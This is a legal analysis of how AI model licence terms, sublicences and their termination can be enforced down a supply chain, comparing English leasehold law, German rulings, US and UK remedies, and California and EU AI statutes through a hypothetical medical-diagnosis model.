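If licences worked like leases, Dunmore could end Finch's licence, and Appleby would then lose its permission to use the model. SCL's *Sub-licence Survivor* (2013) describes this as the conventional view in the UK, on the reasoning that a sublicensee cannot have greater rights than the company that granted the sublicence. The High Court cast doubt on that view in *VLM Holdings v Ravensworth* (2013).

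VLM Holdings, an Irish company, owned software that estate agents used to lay out property particulars for printing. Its British subsidiary ran the business under an informal, unwritten licence. One customer, Spicerhaart, did not want to depend on the subsidiary's servers, so it negotiated a sublicence to keep its own copy. When the subsidiary went into liquidation, VLM Holdings ended the subsidiary's licence and gave a rival printer, Ravensworth, exclusive rights. Ravensworth later told Spicerhaart to stop using the software.

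Mann J held that Spicerhaart could continue. According to a solicitor's account in the Law Gazette (2013), he reasoned that a sublicence is only a permission, unlike a sublease, which is a smaller property right that depends on a larger one. The parent had authorised its subsidiary to grant sublicences, so the subsidiary had in effect acted as the parent's agent. Ending the subsidiary's authority to grant new sublicences did not cancel those it had already granted.

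This fits better than it may seem with *Islington v Green*, where the occupier's right did not outlast the housing association's licence. In both cases the result depended on what the owner had authorised the middleman to grant.

The reach of *VLM* is unclear. SCL expected it to matter mainly where a subsidiary grants the sublicence, but Finch is independent of Dunmore. Developers can also draft around the decision. In *Cut off the head but beware that the sub-licence may not die* (2013), the law firm RPC advises owners to permit only sublicences that end automatically with the head licence. Appleby would have good reason to resist such a term, since it could lose its app because of a dispute between Dunmore and Finch, and it would have no equivalent of section 146(4) to rely on.

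If Appleby's sublicence did survive, Dunmore would also have difficulty enforcing the promise to supervise diagnoses, because Appleby made it to Finch, not Dunmore. The Law Gazette raises the same difficulty about royalties, because VLM Holdings was not a party to Spicerhaart's contract. English land law once had a similar gap. After a surrender, a subtenant could stay until the end of the sublease without paying rent or keeping its covenants, because the surrender had extinguished the interest of the only landlord who could enforce them. Parliament dealt with this in 1730 and 1845, and the head landlord now becomes the subtenant's direct landlord on the terms of the sublease. No English statute does the same for sublicences.

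### The German rulings

Germany's Federal Court of Justice has gone further than *VLM*. In *M2Trade*, it held that a sublicence survived even though the developer had ended the head licence for non-payment. The court reasoned that a sublicensee can usually neither foresee nor prevent the end of the head licence, and that losing the sublicence could destroy its business. It considered that the developer could largely protect itself by claiming the sublicence fees.

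The Bundesgerichtshof's *Take Five* (2012), decided the same day, concerned Paul Desmond's jazz tune. Desmond had granted the publishing rights to a Californian company, which licensed them for Europe to a second publisher. In 1962 that publisher licensed them for Germany and Austria to a German publisher. In 1986 the Californian company and its licensee settled a lawsuit by ending the European licence, and agreed that the rights of all sublicensees would end too. The court held that the German publisher kept its exclusive rights, which last until 2047, because it had not taken part in the settlement and the Californian company had originally consented to exclusive sublicences.

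*Take Five* resembles a surrender, so an English land lawyer would find it familiar. *M2Trade* is closer to a forfeiture, which in England would have ended a sublease. The 1709 Blog (2012) concluded that why the head licence ended would matter little or not at all in Germany, and that the principle also covered other intellectual property, since the court's patent judges had raised no objection.

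However, a sublicence does not always survive. According to Hoffmann's *Der Bestandsschutz von Unterlizenzen* (2015), it survives if the cause of the termination lies outside the sublicensee's "sphere". If Dunmore ended Finch's licence because Appleby was allowing unsupervised diagnosis, Appleby could hardly claim that the cause lay outside its sphere. The court also described survival as the usual result, not an absolute one. In *M2Trade* the developer argued that its licence had allowed only sublicences that would end with it, but the contract was oral and nobody had shown what it said. A clear written term, in place before Appleby received its rights, would give Dunmore a much better argument.

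### Termination clauses and direct licences

Developers of open-weight models have taken different approaches to ending a licence:

| Licence | When permission ends | What the licensee must then do |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | Meta may end the agreement for any breach | Delete the model and stop using it |
| Gemma, first three generations | Google may end the agreement for any breach | Delete the model and its derivatives, and stop using and distributing them |
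| CreativeML Open RAIL-M | No general right to terminate; the copyright permission is "irrevocable" but subject to the licence's terms | Nothing specified |
| Apache 2.0 | The patent permission ends if the licensee brings certain patent claims; the copyright permission is irrevocable | Nothing specified |

The Open RAIL-M licence is irrevocable, but a developer that holds copyright could still argue that a forbidden use fell outside the permission. It could not respond to one breach by withdrawing permission for everything else, as a landlord can.

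With a direct licence, ending Finch's rights does not affect Appleby, whose permission comes from Dunmore. Version 2 of the GPL expressly provides that a distributor that breaks the licence automatically loses its rights, but the people it supplied keep theirs as long as they comply. This protects innocent users, but it also means Dunmore cannot put pressure on Appleby by threatening Finch. Dunmore has to show that Appleby itself broke the terms, and then end Appleby's licence separately.

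If copyright does not protect the weights, ending a licence also achieves little, because the duty to delete the model is then purely contractual and binds only those who accepted the terms.

### Files that keep working and accounts that close

When Lund forfeits Tate's lease, a court can order bailiffs to clear the shop, but downloaded weights keep working after a licence ends because running them requires nothing from Dunmore. Open RAIL-M reserves the developer's right to restrict use of the model "remotely or otherwise", but an ordinary weights file has no mechanism for this. Keeping the weights private does not always help either, since Anthropic could not switch off the version of Claude on the Department of War's systems.

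An API account is different, because Dunmore can close it and stop Appleby's app at once. This is the closest equivalent to forfeiture in an AI chain, and in some ways it is harsher. Section 146 does not apply, so Dunmore has to give notice or time to fix the problem only if its contract or another law requires it.

English courts have a wider power to relieve people from forfeiture, but it covers only rights of ownership or possession. In *Manchester Ship Canal v Vauxhall Motors* (2019), Vauxhall had a perpetual licence to drain water into the canal for £50 a year. It forgot to pay, and the canal company ended the licence. The Supreme Court allowed Vauxhall to keep the licence because it gave Vauxhall possession of the drainage works. Appleby possesses nothing on Dunmore's servers, so it would probably have to rely on its contract.

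### Injunctions

Dunmore could instead ask a court to order Appleby to stop offering unsupervised diagnosis. If Appleby has clearly promised not to offer it, an English court will normally grant the order without requiring proof of loss. Lord Cairns took this approach to negative promises in *Doherty v Allman* (1878), a case about a lease. Dunmore could probably get this order more easily than one requiring Appleby to run a system of clinical supervision, because a court might have to police that system for years.

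American courts are more cautious about granting injunctions. Since *eBay v MercExchange* (2006), a claimant seeking a permanent injunction has had to show irreparable harm that money cannot adequately compensate. The court also considers the hardship to each side and the public interest. After Robert Jacobsen won his appeal over the model-train software, the trial court refused him a preliminary injunction in 2009 because he had not produced evidence of the harm he was suffering. Katzer settled the following year, agreeing to pay $100,000 and accepting an injunction.

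The public interest could help either side in a dispute about medical software. Dunmore would point to the danger of unchecked diagnoses. Appleby might reply that its patients would otherwise see nobody, and could cite Henderson and Lemley, who say blanket bans on AI medical diagnosis are arguably harmful to society. That criticism is weaker against Dunmore's ban, which allows diagnosis under supervision.

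An injunction against Appleby would not stop other companies with copies of the weights. Dunmore could ask a court to make a hosting company reveal who uploaded or runs a particular copy (in English law, a *Norwich Pharmacal* order). But it would still have to bring a claim against each person it found.

### Damages without a loss

Damages for breach of contract normally compensate the claimant for its own loss. Dunmore, which gave its weights away, may not have lost any money, so a court could find a breach and award only a token sum.

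Property owners can sometimes recover damages even when a breach has not reduced the value of their property. In *Wrotham Park v Parkside Homes* (1974), a builder put up 14 houses in breach of a restrictive covenant. The houses had not reduced the value of the claimant's estate, and the judge did not want to order the demolition of occupied homes. He awarded £2,500, or 5% of the builder's expected profit, as a reasonable price for releasing the covenant.

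Dunmore might ask for the fee that Appleby would have paid for release from the ban. But in *One Step v Morris-Garner* (2018), the Supreme Court limited such awards to cases where the breach takes away a valuable asset that the right created or protected. Rights over land, intellectual property and confidential information can qualify, but a former owner's promise not to compete with the care business in that case did not. So Dunmore would have a reasonable claim to a fee if it owned copyright in the weights, but a weak one if it had only a contract.

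Dunmore could avoid much of this difficulty by fixing in advance a sum payable for breach. In *ParkingEye v Beavis* (2015), a driver overstayed the two-hour limit in a free car park by nearly an hour. The company managing it had lost nothing, but the Supreme Court upheld its £85 charge because the charge protected a legitimate interest in managing the spaces and was not out of all proportion to it. A developer that gives a model away on terms is in a similar position, but it would still have to give prominent notice of the charge and justify a sum much larger than £85.

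In the United States, the owner of a registered copyright can sometimes claim damages set by statute without proving a loss. This would help Dunmore, but Dunmore would first have to persuade the Copyright Office or a court that the weights qualify for copyright. For claims about outputs, Henderson and Lemley point to *X Corp v Bright Data*, where the court held that X had not shown any injury from the copying of public posts it did not own. They expect a developer that disclaims ownership of its model's outputs to have the same trouble showing injury.

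### Takedown requests

If someone uploads Dunmore's weights without the licence, Dunmore can send the hosting site a takedown request, which is cheaper than a lawsuit. Under the US *Digital Millennium Copyright Act*, a hosting site can avoid liability for its users' infringements if, among other things, it promptly removes material after a proper notice from the copyright owner. Most sites would rather remove a file than investigate who owns it.

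But the uploader can object by sending a counter-notice, and the site can then put the file back after 10 to 14 business days unless Dunmore has sued. If Dunmore sued, the first issue would be whether anyone owns copyright in model weights. Dunmore could also be liable if it had knowingly misrepresented that the file infringed. These rules help explain why Meta abandoned its takedown campaign over the first Llama model.

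A successful takedown does not affect copies already downloaded and is of little use against Carrow. Appleby's app may not have a public page that offers the weights. Dunmore could send a notice to the company that rents servers to Appleby, but that company might be reluctant to shut down a medical service over an uncertain claim.

### Detection and the record of enforcement

Every remedy depends on finding out about the breach. Lund can see a wine counter from the street, and the underlease in *Amsprop* let the landlords inspect the warehouse. Dunmore has no similar way to check on Carrow's clinic, and would probably hear of a breach from an employee, a patient or a journalist, perhaps after someone had been harmed.

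A company that runs the model itself can look at how customers use it, but Henderson and Lemley pointed out that this may mean examining confidential information. They also thought it unclear how much monitoring developers did. Some terms had no technical safeguard to enforce them. Henderson and Lemley found that models answered requests for medical, financial and legal advice even when the developer's terms restricted it.

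As of December 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had gone to court to enforce its responsible-use terms. They mostly found developers taking action against accounts. OpenAI banned a developer that had built a chatbot imitating the US presidential candidate Dean Phillips for a political action committee supporting his campaign. It also threatened to ban users who tried to make one of its models reveal its hidden reasoning.

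Developers had opportunities to sue, because people had used openly released image models to make sexual images of real people without their consent, which almost all the licences forbade. Henderson and Lemley do not think cost explains the absence of lawsuits, since the companies are very large and some lawyers would probably take such cases for free. They suggest that developers have more to fear from a bad precedent. Many are defending claims that they trained models on websites in breach of those sites' terms. A developer that sued over its own terms might lose on pre-emption, or might win and strengthen the claims against it.

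Microsoft did go to court that same month, over harmful images made with its Azure OpenAI service. It accused the defendants of using stolen customer credentials to access the service. It sued them under computer-misuse and other laws rather than for breach of contract, so it did not have to prove that they had accepted any terms.

Public authorities can also act without relying on a licence. In August 2024 the San Francisco City Attorney sued the operators of websites that used modified open models to make non-consensual sexual images. The claim was based on California's law against unfair business practices, so it did not depend on any promise by the operators to the models' developers.

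## Statutes that bind downstream users directly

A legislature can impose a duty on Carrow even though the clinic has promised nothing and Dunmore may have no copyright. Parliament did something similar for landlords in section 3(5) of the 1995 Act, which lets them enforce use restrictions against any occupier of the premises. Some AI statutes work through the licence, by specifying what developers must require of the people they supply. Others regulate a use directly, regardless of who made the model or what its licence allowed.

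### The California AI Transparency Act

The California AI Transparency Act began as a statute that works through licences. It requires developers of systems that generate images, video or audio to put a "latent disclosure" in the output, meaning hidden, machine-readable data that identifies the developer, the system and the time of creation. The Act does not apply to text, so it does not cover Dunmore's diagnostic model. Suppose Dunmore also publishes an image generator, Finch fine-tunes it, and Appleby uses Finch's version in an advertising app. Finch or Appleby might remove the part that adds the disclosure, so a duty on Dunmore alone would be easy to evade.

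The original rule, passed in 2024, resembled a headlease with a forfeiture clause. Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.3*, a developer had to "require by contract" that its licensee keep the disclosure working. A developer that learned a licensee had disabled the disclosure had to revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee then had to stop using the system. The statute itself imposed the duty to stop, so that duty did not depend on copyright in the weights.

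The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) delayed the Act's start from 1 January to 2 August 2026. If a licensee carried on after losing its licence, the Attorney General or a local government lawyer could ask a court to stop it. Dunmore could not have sued under the Act because it gives private parties no right to do so, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026).

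The original rule was in force for less than two months. On 30 September 2026 California enacted SB 1000, which took effect immediately. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) sets out the new procedure:

| | 2 August to 30 September 2026 | Since 30 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those whose publicly accessible system had over a million monthly users | Those with a publicly accessible system of any size |
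| On granting a licence | Require the licensee by contract to keep the disclosure | Notify the licensee of its duties under the Act |
| On learning of a breach | Revoke the licence within 96 hours | End the licence or send a notice within 72 hours |
| What the licensee must do | Stop using the system once the licence is revoked | Within 96 hours of a notice, fix the system or stop using and supplying it, and report back |
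| If the licensee does neither | Public authorities can seek an injunction | The developer must report the licensee to the Attorney General |

One aim was to fit the Act to "common licensing practices", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000 (Becker)* (2026). The old duty to revoke was awkward for developers that used an irrevocable licence such as Apache 2.0. They can now send a notice instead, which also gives the licensee a chance to put things right, as a section 146 notice does for a tenant facing forfeiture.

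TechNet, a technology trade association, complained that an earlier draft made developers police the people downstream. Under the final Act, a developer has to act only when it knows of a breach by a licensee it can identify, and it has no duty to monitor anyone. If an anonymous user downloads Dunmore's image generator and strips out the disclosure, Dunmore will probably never have to act.

The original rule was unclear about anyone beyond the first licensee, because it did not require Finch to pass the term on. If Appleby had a direct licence from Dunmore, the rule covered it as Dunmore's licensee. If Appleby had only a sublicence from Finch, it was arguably not a licensee under the Act unless Finch's own version had more than a million monthly users.

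SB 1000 closes much of this gap by removing the user threshold. The Act covers anyone who "creates, codes, or otherwise produces" a generative system that is publicly accessible in California. *SB 1000 Everyone Is a Covered Provider Now*, a blog post written before the bill passed, makes this point in its title. Finch probably produces such a system when it publishes a fine-tuned image generator, and if so, it must itself include the disclosure and notify Appleby of the Act's requirements. A court may still have to decide how much someone must change a model to have "produced" their own system.

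From 1 January 2027 the Act will also apply to websites that offer model weights for download. Under the 2025 amendment, they may not knowingly make available a system that lacks the required disclosures. A hosting site may never have taken a licence from Dunmore, so Dunmore's terms may well not bind it. The Act puts no duty on someone who only uses Appleby's app to make pictures.

### What the EU AI Act requires along the chain

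Article 53(1)(b) of the EU's *AI Act* (2024) requires providers of general-purpose models to supply documentation to companies that intend to build the models into their own systems. An annex lists the minimum contents, which include the model's licence and "the acceptable use policies applicable". Providers can comply by following an official code of practice. Chae and colleagues note that the code's standard form covers intended uses and restrictions.

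Dunmore would owe this information to Appleby even though Appleby got the weights from Finch. Finch probably would not owe it, because under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, a company that modifies a model generally becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Fine-tuning on clinical notes would normally take far less.

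Article 53 does not oblige Appleby to obey the policy. But if Dunmore has sent Appleby the policy, Appleby can hardly deny knowing about the ban on unsupervised diagnosis. That would help Dunmore argue that Appleby accepted the terms by using the model, or that Appleby knew about Finch's promises when it persuaded Finch to break them.

Article 53(2) exempts developers from supplying the documentation for models released under a free and open-source licence if the weights and certain other information are public. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations.

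It is debatable whether a licence that bans some uses counts as open source for this purpose. The Open Source Initiative would say no, but the Act requires only that the licence allow people to access, use, modify and distribute the model. In its guidelines, the Commission rejects licences limited to research or non-commercial use, and those that restrict use once a product passes a set number of users. The Llama licences would not qualify because of their 700-million-user threshold. But the guidelines allow some proportionate safety terms that keep a model out of seriously dangerous uses. Dunmore could argue that its diagnosis ban is such a term, though the guidelines do not bind the courts.

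Oddly, this means a developer with commercial restrictions has to send its acceptable-use policy to downstream companies, while one whose only restrictions are narrow safety terms may be exempt, even though those terms matter most for safety.

The Act imposes heavier duties on "high-risk" systems, which include many medical devices. Article 25 determines who has to comply when someone along the chain changes a system. Suppose Appleby sells an app for writing up clinical notes, and Carrow repurposes it to diagnose patients. If that change makes the system high-risk, Carrow becomes its provider and takes on a provider's duties, such as managing risks and keeping technical documentation. Appleby would have to cooperate with Carrow and hand over information, unless it had "clearly specified" that nobody was to turn its app into a high-risk system. Appleby's restriction would therefore have legal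 effect even if Carrow had not agreed to it.

Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with its component suppliers, covering the information and technical access the provider needs. The exception for free and open-source components does not extend to general-purpose models. Read literally, the article could therefore require a contract between Appleby and whoever supplied the weights, though it is hard to see how that would work for a file that anyone can download. Any such agreement would concern information and need not restrict what Appleby does with the model.

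Article 26 matters more for Carrow itself, because an organisation that uses a high-risk system must follow its instructions and assign competent people to oversee it. If Appleby's instructions require a clinician to check each diagnosis, Carrow would break the law by skipping the check. Article 26 comes closer than any other provision to making Dunmore's ban bind the clinic. But Appleby supplies the instructions, so Dunmore would have to get Appleby to include the requirement, and a public authority would enforce it.

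None of the duties on high-risk systems applies yet. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

### Rules on use, whoever holds the model

The same amendment added a ban on AI "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs of people into sexual images. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026 and also covers AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. It is part of the Act's list of prohibited practices, which generally covers both supplying and using a system. Companies that break these prohibitions can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

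An app maker that downloaded the model under the MIT licence is still subject to this ban. The Act exempts many free and open-source systems from its rules, but not those that fall under its prohibitions. The ban applies to AI systems, so a general-purpose image model is not banned just because somebody could build such an app with it. The Act also does not impose a user's duties on people acting in a purely personal capacity, so other laws must cover a teenager who makes a picture of a classmate at home.

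San Francisco relied on a much older statute, California's law against unfair business practices, when it sued nudification sites. The law lets public lawyers sue over business conduct that breaks other laws, and the city cited laws on deepfake pornography and child sexual abuse material. The city did not have to trace which model each site had started from. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the complaint reported more than 200 million visits to such sites in the first half of 2024.

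California has since made such claims easier. Pillsbury's *California AI Law Table* lists AB 621, a 2025 statute that creates civil liability for making or distributing non-consensual deepfake pornography, and warns businesses about private lawsuits. The person depicted can sue under such a statute, whereas a developer may have no loss of its own.

Another 2025 statute, AB 316, prevents defendants in any California civil case about harm caused by AI from arguing that the AI acted autonomously. LexBlog notes that this could cover people who develop, modify or use a system. If a patient in California sued Dunmore, Finch, Appleby and Carrow over a wrong diagnosis, none of them could use that defence, but the patient would still have to prove that each defendant was legally responsible.

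Statutes that do not mention AI may also apply to Carrow. In England, a clinic that provides diagnostic services generally has to register with the Care Quality Commission, the health and care regulator, and must provide care safely. If Carrow let an unreliable app diagnose patients with nobody checking, the regulator could act regardless of Dunmore's terms. But the duty to provide care safely is less precise than Dunmore's ban. Carrow could argue that the app was reliable enough to use alone, which would not be a defence under the ban.

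### Private terms or public law

Henderson and Lemley argue that statutes, "not private fiat", should separate good uses of AI from bad ones. They see advantages in many private terms being unenforceable, because such terms can discourage honest research, limit competition and give developers something like a copyright that Congress never granted. They acknowledge that developers would then have fewer ways to stop harmful misuse. They took the original California Act as a sign that legislators had too much faith in licence terms. SB 1000 moves some way towards their position by replacing a promise to the developer with statutory duties.

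Chae and colleagues want to improve the licences instead, by combining their rewritten Apache 2.0 with better safety documentation. They accept that developers will struggle to detect breaches or sue across borders, but say a policy can still shape what people regard as acceptable. They would rely partly on other measures, such as making users acknowledge safety information before downloading, encouraging them to report misuse, rewarding well-documented models with badges or better visibility, and having hosting sites remove models that people repeatedly misuse.

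The two positions overlap. Chae and colleagues rely on Henderson and Lemley for the doubt about whether copyright protects model weights, and they leave regulation and liability law outside their proposal. The two sides disagree mainly about how much a private list of banned uses should count when no statute covers the same conduct.

Developers can write rules faster than legislatures can. Licences for image generators forbade non-consensual sexual images years before the EU's ban applied. California took two years to bring its Act into force and then rewrote it within two months. But the licences had little visible effect on nudification sites. A new licence also does little about copies obtained on older terms, whereas a statute can cover those copies from the day it takes effect. Private terms are most useful before a legislature has acted, if somebody is willing to enforce them.

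Legitimacy is a stronger argument for legislation. While California was considering SB 1000, Disability Rights California pointed out that some people with conditions such as cerebral palsy speak through AI voice tools. The disclosure rules could label their words as synthetic and reveal their disability. The final Act exempts systems designed mainly as assistive technology until 2029. The people who speak through these tools might have had no contract with any developer, and a company writing its own policy would not have had to hear from them.

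Chae and colleagues cite Klyman's view that private restrictions on conduct are defensible only if they are clear, predictable and proportionate, and society broadly agrees that the conduct is wrong. A ban on nonconsensual sexual images of real people easily meets the last condition. Dunmore's diagnosis ban may not, because people reasonably disagree about how far to trust AI in medicine, and a patient who cannot get an appointment may prefer an unchecked diagnosis to none. A health regulator seems better placed than Dunmore to settle that question, and can revise its answer as models improve.

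Legislation is not always preferable on this ground, though. A developer may refuse to support something the law allows, as Anthropic did when the Department of War wanted procurement terms permitting any lawful use. If only public law could restrict AI, a model's users would depend on the judgment of whichever government they live under.

In 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration suggested a compromise in which a government body could review and approve model licences before developers release the weights (quoted in Henderson and Lemley). Approval might make the restrictions more legitimate, but it would not by itself make them binding on Appleby.

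Private terms seem to have an advantage across borders, because a developer can offer the same licence worldwide while each statute has a limited territory. The EU Act covers foreign companies that supply systems in the EU and some whose systems' outputs people use there. California's Act applies only to systems that are publicly accessible in the state. An operator can sometimes avoid a statute by blocking visitors from the place it covers.

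But a worldwide licence still has to be enforced in court, and a London judgment is of little use against an anonymous operator with no assets there. Developers in some countries may also choose not to restrict their models. DeepSeek's R1 licence, for example, contains no use restrictions, but the EU's ban on nudification apps applies wherever an app's model comes from.

Hosting sites may be the most practical place to enforce either kind of rule internationally, because many developers in different countries publish through the same few sites. Chae and colleagues propose that those sites voluntarily remove misused models, and California will soon require them to keep out image generators that they know lack the disclosure. These measures would make a forbidden version harder to find, but people who had already downloaded it would still have their copies.
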